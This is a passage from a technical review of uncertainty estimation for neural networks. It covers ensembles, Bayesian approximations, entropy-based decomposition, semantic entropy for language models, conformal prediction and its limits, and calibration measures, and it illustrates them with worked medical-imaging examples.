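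Disagreement among networks may need to be judged relative to the size of their predictions. In *Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Models in Atomistic Simulations*, Fonea, Peles and colleagues (2025) trained 25 networks to predict the forces on atoms in sodium and aluminium, each on a random 80% of the training data. They hoped that a large spread in the predictions would reveal unfamiliar conditions. This worked when networks trained on sodium at 300 K were tested at 2,000 K. But when networks trained at 2,000 K were tested at 300 K, the spread fell because forces are smaller in cold metal. These networks still did worse on the cold metal than networks trained at 300 K. The method could detect unfamiliar conditions in both directions only after Fonea and colleagues divided the spread by the typical size of the predicted forces.

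An ensemble needs several trained networks, so a hospital that has bought access to only one network can't build an ensemble afterwards. Some ensembles use fewer computing resources by sharing most of the weights between members, but then the members tend to agree too much. Gillis and Trappenberg cite recent tests in which the members of BatchEnsemble, a popular design of this kind, behaved almost identically.

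### How close do the approximations come?

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) computed a reference posterior using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method simulates a particle moving through the space of possible weights and records its position at intervals. Given enough time, the particle visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the calculation ran on 512 specialised chips and took as much computing as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. The table compares methods that need less computing with this reference. Agreement is the share of test images for which a method and the reference predicted the same class.

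| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with the reference | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference posterior | 89.6% | 94.0% (between separate runs) | 70.9% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 75.4% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% |
| Best cheap sampler | 89.6% | 92.7% | 76.4% |

The ensemble, which many researchers had regarded as a non-Bayesian shortcut, came closer to the Bayesian answer than variational inference did. The low-compute sampler, which adds calculated noise to ordinary training steps, came closer still. But the reference did worse than the ensemble, and about as badly as a single network, on images with added noise, blur and similar damage. So a better approximation to the posterior need not give better predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The toy network suggests one possible reason: where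 the training images never varied, the weights keep the spread the prior gave them, and damage to the images may make those weights affect the predictions.

The choice of prior made little difference on familiar data. When Izmailov and colleagues tried three differently shaped priors on a network that classifies film reviews, accuracy stayed between 86.3% and 86.9%. They concluded that the network's structure matters more than the prior. Wenzel and colleagues had earlier found that Bayesian networks work well only if one artificially sharpens the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues disputed this, and traced most of the effect to adding altered copies of the training images to the training set.

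The reference also has limits. Nobody can prove that the particle visited every important region, and even a perfect posterior is correct only for the chosen network structure and prior.

Sampling has since become more practical. *Position* (2026) argues that Bayesian deep learning should now turn to it, while acknowledging that earlier samplers often got stuck in improbable regions or ran very slowly. In the benchmarks of *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026), sampling gave better predictions and better measures of doubt than Bayesian approximations that need less computation, though some of the networks had only about 700 parameters. In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026), a comparison on networks that make predictions from tables of data, a plain ensemble delivered most of the attainable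 improvement, and samplers that explored the surroundings of single solutions delivered less. These results are compatible, because *On the Interplay* compares samplers mainly with approximations that ensembles also tend to beat. For most users, an ensemble remains the sensible default if they have enough computing power to train one.

### Distance from the training data

Some methods measure how unusual an input is and need only one pass through one network. The layer before the output turns each scan into a list of numbers called features. After training, people record the features of all the training scans and fit a bell-shaped distribution to each class. A new scan counts as doubtful if its features lie far from every distribution. In the toy example, all training scans lie on the line x₁ = x₂, so a scan at (1, 0) stands out.

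However, a network can give very different scans the same features. If it has learned to detect only a bright spot, it will give a photograph of a street lamp nearly the same features as a tumour. Designers therefore limit how much each layer can stretch the distances between inputs, and some designs also limit how much it can shrink them. Inputs that start far apart should then remain far apart. Gillis and Trappenberg rate the best of these methods close to ensembles at recognising unfamiliar inputs, with a fraction of the computation, but warn that results depend heavily on the network's design and training.

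Evidential networks also need only one pass. They output something like two counts of evidence instead of one probability. Counts of 8 for disease and 2 against give a probability of 80%. Counts of 80 and 20 give the same probability but indicate much less doubt about it. But the counts are themselves learned, and without further precautions they can be large for inputs unlike anything in the training data.

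The approximate costs compare as follows, mostly according to Gillis and Trappenberg.

| Method | Training cost | Cost per output |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax; mean and variance | One network | One pass |
| Variational inference | About double | Several passes |
| Laplace, last layer only | One network, plus the curvature | About one pass |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One network | Many passes |
| Deep ensemble of five | Five networks | Five passes |
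| Distance or evidence | One network, specially trained | One pass |

Distance methods use a network's activations, and the Laplace approximation uses the curvature of its loss, so both are white-box methods. But they use these only as numbers in a calculation, so nobody has to understand what the network computes.

### Splitting the doubt into two parts

Suppose five networks in an ensemble give a scan disease probabilities of 0.90, 0.80, 0.85, 0.20 and 0.25. The mean is 0.60, the same as if all five had given 0.60, but a doctor would want to know that the networks fall into two camps. The standard tool for this is entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain an outcome is:

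H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

It is 1 bit for a 50% chance and 0 for a certain outcome. The calculation has three steps.

1. The entropy of the mean, H(0.60), is 0.971 bits. This is the total uncertainty.
2. The entropies of the five separate outputs are 0.469, 0.722, 0.610, 0.722 and 0.811 bits. Their average, 0.667, counts as aleatoric, because it is the doubt that would remain if one knew which network was right.
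3. The difference, 0.304 bits, counts as epistemic.

If all five networks had given 0.60, the total would still be 0.971 bits, but all of it would be aleatoric. The total minus the aleatoric part is also called the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of network. It is how much one would expect to learn about which network is right by seeing the diagnosis.

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) still describes this decomposition as principled and popular, but notes that it has critics. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues made the most detailed case against it in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022), where they argue that the epistemic part measures conflict rather than ignorance. If a learner has no information and treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible,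 its uncertainty should be almost entirely epistemic, but the formula makes only 0.28 bits epistemic and 0.72 aleatoric. The epistemic part reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half the networks are certain of disease and the other half are certain of health, although that is a much more definite state of knowledge than treating every probability as equally plausible.

The aleatoric part is unreliable too, because it is an average over networks that may all be poorly trained. Wimmer and colleagues trained ensembles of ten networks on growing shares of CIFAR-10. The noise in the images didn't change, so the aleatoric estimate should have risen to its true value and settled there, but it started high and fell as the networks learned. When they blurred the images until accuracy collapsed, the epistemic estimate stayed low and almost flat. They also doubt that the two parts should add up to the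 total. A learner with no data ought to have maximum total and epistemic uncertainty, and if both use the same scale, nothing is left for the aleatoric part, however noisy the data are.

The size of each part also depends on the formula. For the same five networks, the law of total variance from the first section gives a total of 0.24, of which 0.095, or 40%, is epistemic, compared with 31% for entropy. Other researchers compare the networks pair by pair, but the most common pairwise measure has no upper limit, so one extreme network can dominate the result. Between outputs of 0.90 and 0.25 the measure is 1.4 bits, but if the second output were 0.0001 it would be 11.5 bits.

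These objections apply most strongly to treating 0.304 bits as a measured amount of ignorance. The number is still useful as a measure of disagreement, because it distinguishes a scan on which the networks' predictions conflict from one on which they all give uncertain predictions. The first kind of scan needs another reading by a specialist, and the second may need a different kind of test.

For measurements the two parts can go into a single range. Many methods simply add them, but one estimate may be much too large or too small. Azizi and colleagues use

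prediction ± (γ₁ × aleatoric part + γ₂ × epistemic part)

and choose the multipliers γ₁ and γ₂ on data kept out of training. Across 17 data sets their ranges were on average 28.3% and 17.5% narrower than those of two methods that each used only one of the parts, while still reaching the intended coverage.

### Doubt in language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a softmax probability for each possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which favours short answers. Three tokens with a probability of 0.8 each give 0.51, while twenty tokens with 0.95 each give only 0.36, even though each of the twenty was more probable. Averaging per token corrects for length but not for wording. Asked what causes scurvy, a model may divide its probability between "lack of vitamin C", "vitamin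 C deficiency" and "too little ascorbic acid". Each wording then has a low probability, even if the probabilities of all the wordings for that cause add up to nearly 1.

Semantic entropy measures doubt about meaning instead. In its simplest version it works like this.

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A second language model usually makes this judgement.
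3. Calculate the entropy of the group sizes.

Suppose that seven of ten answers blame a lack of vitamin C, two a lack of iron and one an infection. The semantic entropy is

−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 1.16 bits.

If all ten answers were worded differently, an entropy based on wording would be 3.32 bits, so most of the apparent doubt would have come from the choice of words. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, the method has become a reliable detector of hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. It needs no access to the model's weights, but generating ten answers takes ten times as much computation as generating one, and grouping them takes more. Ten answers are also a small sample, so a meaning that the model produces 10% of the time has a 35% chance of not appearing. Semantic entropy also depends on the sampling temperature, and at a temperature of zero it is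 usually zero for every question. A high value does not always mean ignorance, since "Name a city in France" has a high semantic entropy even if every answer is right.

If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its semantic entropy is zero. This happens when the model has learned a common misconception, and the score is then the same as for a well-known fact.

A user can also ask the model how confident it is. This takes only a few extra tokens and works with any chatbot. Researchers have trained models to predict whether their own answers are correct, with some success. But "90% sure" is itself generated text, and the model may not have calculated a probability to produce it. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, such reports take little computation but are fragile, because their accuracy varies with the wording of the request and declines on unfamiliar material. They regard most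 current scores for language models, including semantic entropy, as heuristics that correlate with errors but don't estimate any well-defined quantity.

Ensembles of separately trained language models would be the natural alternative, but few organisations can afford to train a large model several times. Very large networks may also already contain something like an ensemble. Gillis and Trappenberg cite work by Kirsch which found that disagreement between such networks can collapse, so that several provide little more information than one.

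### Errors that all the networks share

Each of these methods measures doubt within a chosen family of models. A Bayesian network's family is every setting of the weights in one structure, under one prior. An ensemble's family is the set of models that one training recipe produces from different starting points. Semantic entropy uses the range of answers from a single model. If every member makes the same mistake, the members agree, and the measured doubt is low.

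Suppose the people who labelled the hospital's training scans used images with the wrong scale and recorded every 15 mm tumour as 12 mm. Five networks trained on these labels might measure a new 15 mm tumour as 11.8, 11.9, 12.0, 12.1 and 12.2 mm. The standard deviation of these measurements is 0.14 mm, so the true width is more than twenty standard deviations from their mean. Fonea and colleagues state that their measure cannot detect this kind of uniform bias.

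The training method can produce the same effect even when the labels are perfect. Developers often add a penalty for large weights, which in the toy network pushes every ensemble member to w₁ = w₂ = 0.5, whatever its starting weights. All the networks then give the new scan a score of 0.5, although the data support any other score equally well.

Wimmer and colleagues mention in a footnote that the true relationship may lie outside the chosen family of models, and that most analyses leave this possibility out because it is hard to treat mathematically. In principle, the resulting uncertainty is still epistemic.

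A more varied set of models can reveal more errors. Azizi and colleagues build on a procedure that prepares the data in several ways, trains several types of model on each version, keeps the ones that predict best and retrains those on random resamples. If an error comes from one way of cleaning the data or one type of model, the others will probably give different predictions. But all the models learn from the same labels, so comparing them would not reveal a wrong scale in those labels.

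## Can a prediction range be guaranteed without knowing how the network works?

The five networks that measured a 15 mm tumour as about 12 mm agreed closely, so comparing them with each other didn't reveal the error. Comparing their outputs with correct measurements of a few hundred tumours would have revealed it quickly. Conformal prediction uses that kind of comparison to produce a range for each new case. It guarantees how often the ranges contain the right answer, and the guarantee holds for any network, even an inaccurate one or one that nobody understands. It requires labelled cases from outside the training set and one assumption about where new cases come from.

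Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced the method in the late 1990s. Most people now use a simpler version from 2002, split conformal prediction.

### From 500 scans to a range

Suppose the hospital has 500 scans that were not used to train the network, and specialists have measured the tumour's width on each one. These scans are the calibration set. The hospital wants ranges that contain the true width 90% of the time, so it accepts a miss rate α of 0.10.

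1. Choose a score of misfit, a number that grows as a possible answer y fits the network's output f(x) less well. For a width, the simplest choice is |y − f(x)|.
2. Calculate this score for every calibration scan, using the true width as y.
3. Sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Here 501 × 0.90 = 450.9, so k = 451. Call this score q.
4. For a new scan, return every answer whose score is at most q.

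If the 451st smallest error is 3.1 mm, a tumour that the network measures as 14 mm gets a range of 10.9 to 17.1 mm.

The same steps work for a choice between diagnoses. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, use one minus the softmax probability of the right class as the score. If q is 0.85, the set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. If the network assigns a scan 80% for cancer, 17% for an infection and 3% for a scar, the set is "cancer or infection". The percentages don't have to be correct. If the network is overconfident, the right diagnosis will often have a low probability in the calibration set, so q rises and the sets of diagnoses grow.

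For the hospital's yes-or-no network, 90% would be an odd target, because its single answers are already right 95% of the time. The recipe would get down to 90% by giving no answer for the most doubtful scans. With a 99% target, it would answer "either" for those scans, and a radiologist could look at them. A 99% target needs at least 99 calibration cases, and a 90% target needs at least nine. With fewer cases, k is larger than n and the only range that is guaranteed is infinite.

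### Why the ranges contain the answer 90% of the time

Imagine that we already know the true width for the new scan, so we can calculate its score as well. There are now 501 scores. Assume that the cases are exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information and every ordering of the 501 is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 501, if we leave ties aside. The range contains the true width exactly when the new score is no larger than the 451st smallest calibration score, and this happens when its rank among the 501 is 451 or lower. So

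probability that the range contains the true width = 451/501 ≈ 90.02%.

In general the probability is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). Ties can only raise the probability. The recipe uses n + 1 instead of n because the 450th score would have given 89.8%.

This proof does not involve the network's weights, the shape of its errors or its accuracy. A network that outputs 20 mm for every scan would also get ranges with 90% coverage, but they would be too wide to help a doctor. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the guarantee always holds, but the usefulness of the ranges depends mainly on the score.

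Every rank is equally likely only if the scans are exchangeable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are scans drawn without replacement from a single archive, even though they are not independent. Exchangeability fails if the calibration scans were part of the training data, because the network's errors on them will be smaller than on new scans. It also fails if the 500 scans come from 50 patients and the new scan comes from someone else, or if the hospital buys a new scanner. Distribution shift therefore undermines this guarantee as it does other error bars. The guarantee also covers only the width recorded in the label, which may be wrong. If the specialists had used the same wrong scale as the people who labelled the training data, 90% of the ranges would contain the wrongly measured width.

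Split conformal prediction gives about the strongest guarantee available when the network is treated as a black box. *Inductive randomness predictors* (2025) calls it inadmissible, meaning that some other method is never worse and sometimes better, but leaves open whether any such method is clearly more useful. An older version, full conformal prediction, uses all the data for both training and calibration. In general, it requires retraining the network for every candidate answer, which is infeasible for a large network.

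### What the 90% averages over

The 90% is an average over all the patients who might come in and all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. Statisticians call this marginal coverage.

The hospital has only one calibration set, and its 451st score may be a little too low or too high. If the scans are independent draws and there are no ties, the long-run coverage for a single calibration set follows a Beta(451, 50) distribution. Its mean is 90.0% and its standard deviation is 1.3 percentage points, so about 95% of calibration sets of this size give coverage between 87% and 93%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration cases, which reduces the standard deviation to just under one point. A hospital that wants more certainty can use a higher score, such as the 462nd instead of the 451st, so that at least 95% of calibration sets give coverage of 90% or more.

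In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) remarks that this guarantee is very similar to the one for an ordinary test on held-out data. The ordinary test estimates the error rate of a fixed rule, while here people fix the error rate and adjust the rule to match. The result is therefore an average over patients, as it is in the ordinary test.

That average can hide a lot. If the ranges contain the true width for 95% of the patients in one group, which makes up nine tenths of the total, and for only 45% of the rest, the overall coverage is

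0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%.

A range of fixed width easily produces this pattern, since ±3.1 mm may be wider than necessary for sharp scans and much too narrow for blurred ones. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. Her ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall and wrong for every patient under 25. A patient wants conditional coverage, which is a 95% chance that the range is right given their own age, history and symptoms.

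A better score reduces the problem. If the network also outputs a standard deviation σ(x), the hospital can use |y − f(x)|/σ(x) as its score, and the range becomes f(x) ± qσ(x). With q = 2.3, a sharp scan with σ = 1 mm gets ±2.3 mm and a blurred one with σ = 3 mm gets ±6.9 mm. The spread of an ensemble's predictions can replace σ(x). These measures of uncertainty don't have to be correct, but they should be larger where the errors are larger. For diagnoses, a score called adaptive prediction sets adds up the probabilities from the most likely class down to the right one. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend it because sets built with the simpler softmax score include the right class too rarely in hard groups and too often in easy ones. With any score, the proof guarantees coverage only on average.

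### Why nobody can promise 90% for every patient

Vovk, adapting a result by Lei and Wasserman, proved that no score or method can close this gap completely. Suppose a method guarantees 90% coverage at almost every individual input, whatever the distribution of the data. Then at any input that has no chance of repeating exactly, it must return an infinitely long range at least 90% of the time. A version of the proof in the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) goes roughly as follows.

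1. Pick any scan x and any width y, however absurd, such as 900 mm.
2. Imagine a second population that is identical to the real one except that one case in a billion is exactly the scan x, with a true width of 900 mm.
3. In this second population, anyone who sees x can be sure that the answer is 900 mm. A method that keeps its promise there must include 900 mm in its range for x at least 90% of the time.
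4. But even 100,000 labelled scans would contain one of the odd cases with a probability of at most one in 10,000. The data therefore look almost exactly the same in both populations, and the method must include 900 mm for x almost as often in the real one.
5. The odd cases can be as rare as we like, so "almost" disappears. The same argument works for every other width.

For a choice among 100 classes, the same argument means that the average set must contain at least 90 of them.

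The theorem shows that if a method's guarantee must hold for every possible population, its ranges are useless even for populations with well-behaved data. Useful ranges require an assumption, for example that similar scans have similar answers. The guarantee then depends on that assumption, which the calibration data alone cannot establish. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for ranges meant to contain the average or median answer at each input.

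Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could offer a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to require 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the misses, 0.5% of the population, fall in one group that makes up 10%, that group still has 95% coverage. Barber and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, no method can provide this guarantee with ranges that are substantially narrower on average.

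Guaranteeing 90% coverage for every tenth of the population can make prediction sets much larger, because the crude method needs 99% coverage overall. Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, applied adaptive prediction sets to a network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes. The average set had 3.17 classes at 90% coverage and 25.79 at 99%.

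### Promises for chosen groups

The impossibility results still allow guarantees for a limited number of groups chosen in advance. The hospital can follow the recipe separately for each scanner, calculating a different q each time, and every scanner then gets at least 90% coverage. But each group has fewer calibration scans. If only ten of the 500 calibration scans come from the old scanner, q for that scanner is the largest of ten scores, and the resulting coverage has a standard deviation of about eight percentage points. For a target of 95%, ten scans are too few to give any finite range.

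Vovk shows that the recipe also works with a separate q for each label, which gives 90% coverage within each group, patients with the disease and patients without it. But if only 1% of patients are ill, 500 calibration scans will include about five from patients with the disease, and 90% coverage for that group requires at least nine.

Patients often belong to several groups. Barber and colleagues calculate the range for each group that includes the patient and use the widest. This works well for a modest collection of groups, but not for a very rich one. A hospital might want the guarantee to hold for every large enough neighbourhood of similar patients, where a neighbourhood is all inputs within some distance of a given one. With n labelled cases, meeting a slightly stronger form of this guarantee gives no improvement over the crude method once each input consists of at least 2n + 1 numbers.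 A scan of 512 × 512 points contains 262,144 numbers, so 100,000 labelled scans would be too few. The hospital would have to choose a few features, such as age and tumour position, and define similarity by those.

Another approach replaces groups with weights. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes the condition that these methods try to meet:

E[h(X) × (C − 0.90)] = 0,

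where C is 1 if the range contains the answer and 0 if it doesn't, and h is a function of the input. If h is 1 for the old scanner and 0 for the others, this is the promise for one group. If h is the patient's age, it promises 90% coverage in a shifted population where a patient of 80 is twice as common, relative to the original one, as a patient of 40. The hospital can choose a list of such functions and cover all the shifts that can be built from them. A longer list requires more calibration data, and a list of all possible functions would bring back the promise for every individual, which is impossible.

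### When the population changes

If people know how the new population differs from the old one, they can correct for it by weighting the calibration scans. Suppose a tenth of the calibration scans are blurred but half of the second hospital's scans are. Blurred scans are then 5 times as common as in the calibration set and sharp scans 0.56 times as common, so each blurred calibration scan gets a weight of 5 and each sharp one a weight of 0.56. In step 3 of the recipe, the hospital starts from the smallest score and adds up the weights, instead of counting the scores, until it reaches 90% of the total weight, which includes the weight of the new scan.

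This restores the guarantee but loses some precision. The 500 scans now give about as much precision as 180 equally weighted ones, because 50 blurred scans carry half the weight. The method assumes that the link between scan and diagnosis is the same at both hospitals and that the weights are right. People usually have to estimate the weights from unlabelled scans, and any errors in them affect the coverage. Reweighting can't correct for a type of scan that is missing from the calibration set.

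Gradual changes that nobody can describe in advance call for a different method, which adjusts q after every case. With a target of 90%, the hospital might widen the range by 0.45 mm on each side after every miss and narrow it by 0.05 mm after every hit. The adjustments balance when one case in ten is a miss. More exactly, after T cases

change in q = 0.5 mm × (number of misses − 0.1 × T).

If the network's errors never exceed 20 mm, q stays between about 0 and 20 mm, because a wider range never misses and therefore shrinks. The miss rate must then be within about four percentage points of 10% over 1,000 cases, and within 0.4 points over 10,000. This guarantee does not require exchangeability and holds even if an adversary picks the cases.

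But the hospital must learn the true answer soon after each prediction, and biopsies take time. The guarantee also covers only the long-run average, so a method that returned an infinite range for nine of every ten patients and an empty range for the tenth would satisfy it. Just after a sudden change, the ranges can miss many times in a row before q adjusts.

### What has happened in practice

On the photographs in 100 classes, Akhavan Attar and colleagues measured coverage that matched the target at every level from 90% to 99%. But a score based on softmax can produce a misleadingly small set for a hard photograph. The network gave its preferred class a softmax probability of 1.0 for one photograph, and it was right. For another it gave 0.998, but it ranked the true class 27th. A softmax score treats these two photographs almost alike. Standard scores also gave too little coverage for classes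 with few training examples.

They improved the sets by using the raw scores that softmax takes as input. Adding the same amount to every raw score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities don't show how high the scores are overall. A measure that keeps this information was 32.49 for the easy photograph and 14.08 for the hard one. Using it to adjust the score of misfit shrank the average set at 99% coverage from 25.79 classes to 22.90, but barely changed it at 90%, from 3.17 to 3.16. A customer who sees only the final percentages couldn't make this adjustment.

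Scientists often need several predictions at once, and it is harder to get every range right than just one. If ten ranges each have 90% coverage and their misses are independent, all ten are right only 35% of the time. Giving each range 99% coverage guarantees at least 90% for all ten together, but it can make the ranges very wide. Fisher, Herbst and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation*, where they predicted energies, forces and stresses in crystals and had to cover around 100 numbers at once in some tests. They used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also predicts how its errors are correlated, but they expect the method to transfer easily to neural networks.

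When the energy of one crystal is subtracted from that of a similar crystal, the errors tend to cancel. Separate ranges for each energy don't account for this. In an example with slightly deformed silicon crystals and a target coverage of 75%, separate ranges either contained the true energies too rarely or were larger than necessary. Fisher and colleagues got better results from a single ellipse-shaped region that followed the correlations between errors. They also used the regions to calculate other properties, such as stiffness. If a region contains the true energies and the formula for stiffness is exact, the resulting region contains the true stiffness. The guarantee doesn't cover the error from an approximate formula, and Fisher and colleagues warn of pitfalls in that case.

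The recipe works directly for a language model answering multiple-choice questions. For open questions, step 4 is a problem because nobody can list every possible answer. One can sample ten answers and choose among them, but if the right answer is missing from the ten for 15% of questions, no value of q can give 90% coverage.

A system can instead delete doubtful claims from a long answer. People check the claims in 500 calibration answers, and each answer's score is the model's highest confidence in any false claim it contains. If the system then deletes every claim with a confidence at or below the 451st smallest score, the rank argument shows that at least 90% of new answers will contain no false claims. If the model is often confident in false claims, the threshold will be high, so the system will delete many true claims too and may leave some answers empty. The guarantee also requires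 new questions to be exchangeable with the calibration questions, so 500 checked answers about history provide no guarantee for answers to legal questions.

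## How are error bars checked, and do they hold when the inputs change?

Conformal prediction comes with a proof of how often its ranges are right, provided that new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. A softmax percentage or an ensemble's spread has no such proof, so we have to check it against known answers. A network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. One case isn't enough to check this, because a patient given an 80% probability of illness may turn out to be healthy even if the probability was good. But if the network outputs about 80% for 500 scans and only 300 of those patients are ill, its probabilities are too high.

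### From a diagram to a single number

Confidence here means the probability that the network gives to its answer, so an output of 20% for disease is 80% confidence in "no disease". To check calibration, people sort the test outputs into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's mean confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. The points for a calibrated network lie on the diagonal, and those for an overconfident one lie below it.

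The most common summary of the diagram is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σ (share of outputs in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|.

Suppose 1,000 outputs fall into two bins. In one, 600 outputs have a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90. In the other, 400 outputs have a mean confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.60. Then

ECE = 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

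The ECE depends on how the outputs are binned. Suppose the 600 confident outputs consist of 300 with confidence 0.93 and accuracy 0.96, and 300 with confidence 0.97 and accuracy 0.84. In a single bin, the underconfidence of the first group offsets part of the overconfidence of the second. With separate bins, the ECE rises to 0.088, although the network and the data are the same.

Very narrow bins cause the opposite problem, because the accuracy in a bin with few outputs depends mostly on chance. If 1,000 outputs with confidence near 80% are split evenly into 15 bins, even a perfectly calibrated network will have an ECE of about 0.04 on average. An ECE therefore means little without the number of bins and the size of the test set.

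### A calibrated network that is no use

Suppose 10% of the hospital's patients have the disease, and a network outputs a 10% probability of disease for every scan, whatever the scan shows. It always answers "no disease" with 90% confidence, and it is right 90% of the time. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) advise against relying on expected calibration error (ECE) alone because always reporting the base rate is perfectly calibrated but uninformative.

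Proper scoring rules avoid this weakness. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. The Brier score, for example, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is q and the network outputs p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

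which is lowest when p = q. Over a whole test set the score splits into three terms:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability.

The Brier score equals uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate. Resolution measures how far the network separates cases with different risks, and reliability measures miscalibration, so a low value is good. A network that always outputs the base rate of 10% scores 0.09 − 0 + 0 = 0.09. A network that outputs 40% for a fifth of the scans and 2.5% for the rest, with both matching the observed frequencies, is equally well calibrated, but its resolution is 0.0225, so it scores 0.0675. If it output 60% instead of 40% for the same scans, the reliability term would add 0.008 to its score.

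The logarithmic score, which most classifiers are trained to minimise, is also proper but weights rare events very differently from the Brier score. If a patient is ill, lowering the stated probability of disease from 1% to 0.1% raises the Brier score for that case only from 0.980 to 0.998, but raises the logarithmic score from 4.6 to 6.9. Ovadia and colleagues consider the Brier score too insensitive to rare events and warn that the logarithmic score can give them too much weight.

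### Checking ranges and rejecting doubtful outputs

For measurements, the simplest check is observed coverage. If the hospital's network gives 400 tumours a 95% range and 352 of the ranges contain the true width, the observed coverage is 88% and the ranges are too narrow. But a network can achieve any coverage with wide enough ranges, so other measures also consider how wide the ranges are or compare the stated standard deviation with the actual errors. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration*, compared 13 such measures on 26 data sets and found that they often gave conflicting results about whether an adjustment had helped. They warn that this lets researchers pick the measure that makes their method look good.

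A hospital that only wants to know which scans to pass to a radiologist can test how accurate the network is when it answers only the cases it is confident about. Answering only those cases is called selective prediction. In the example with 1,000 outputs, the network is right 78% of the time overall and 90% of the time on the 600 cases with high confidence. People handle the other 400. Weiss and Tonella argue that a supervisor, the component that rejects doubtful outputs, should be judged this way, because errors on rejected inputs do no harm.

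Selective prediction needs only a good ranking of answers by confidence. Researchers often measure this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for a useless ranking and 1 for a perfect one. For the two bins above it is 0.71, and it would still be 0.71 if the network's confidences were 0.99 and 0.98 instead of 0.95 and 0.70.

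### Temperature scaling

A good ranking with bad percentages is easy to repair if people have labelled cases to repair it with. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, made one repair standard. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by one number T before the softmax step. Raw scores of 2.4 and 1.0 give 80%, but with T = 2 they become 1.2 and 0.5 and give 67%. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. People choose the T that gives the best logarithmic score on labelled cases kept out of training. (The "temperature" of a language model is the same operation, applied before the model picks a word.)

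If the two-bin example has two classes, T = 1.5 lowers the confidence of 0.95 to 0.88 and that of 0.70 to 0.64, which reduces the ECE from 0.07 to about 0.03. No single temperature can reduce the ECE to zero, because the two bins need different temperatures.

Guo and colleagues found that the accurate image classifiers of their day were much more overconfident than a small network from the 1990s. Their explanation was that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the training loss by becoming more confident. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. A correction with thousands of adjustable numbers overfitted the held-out cases and raised the ECE to 25.5%.

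Not all later networks were overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three recent designs of image classifier were underconfident on ordinary photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, was more accurate than an older design (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher expected calibration error, or ECE (0.094 against 0.038). Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016. So a user can't assume that a network is overconfident because earlier ones were. On four sets of medical images, the designs ranked differently, and the type of architecture mattered more than its age.

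Guo and colleagues state that all this assumes the cases used for the repair and those used for testing come from the same distribution.

### What happens when the inputs change

Ovadia and colleagues ran the best-known test of error bars without that condition. They trained image classifiers in the usual way, then tested them on copies of the test images damaged in 16 ways, such as by blur or noise, at five levels of intensity. They compared most of the methods for estimating uncertainty that were practical at the time. The table gives the ECE across the 80 damaged versions of each test set. A quarter of the versions had an ECE above the "upper quartile".

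| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
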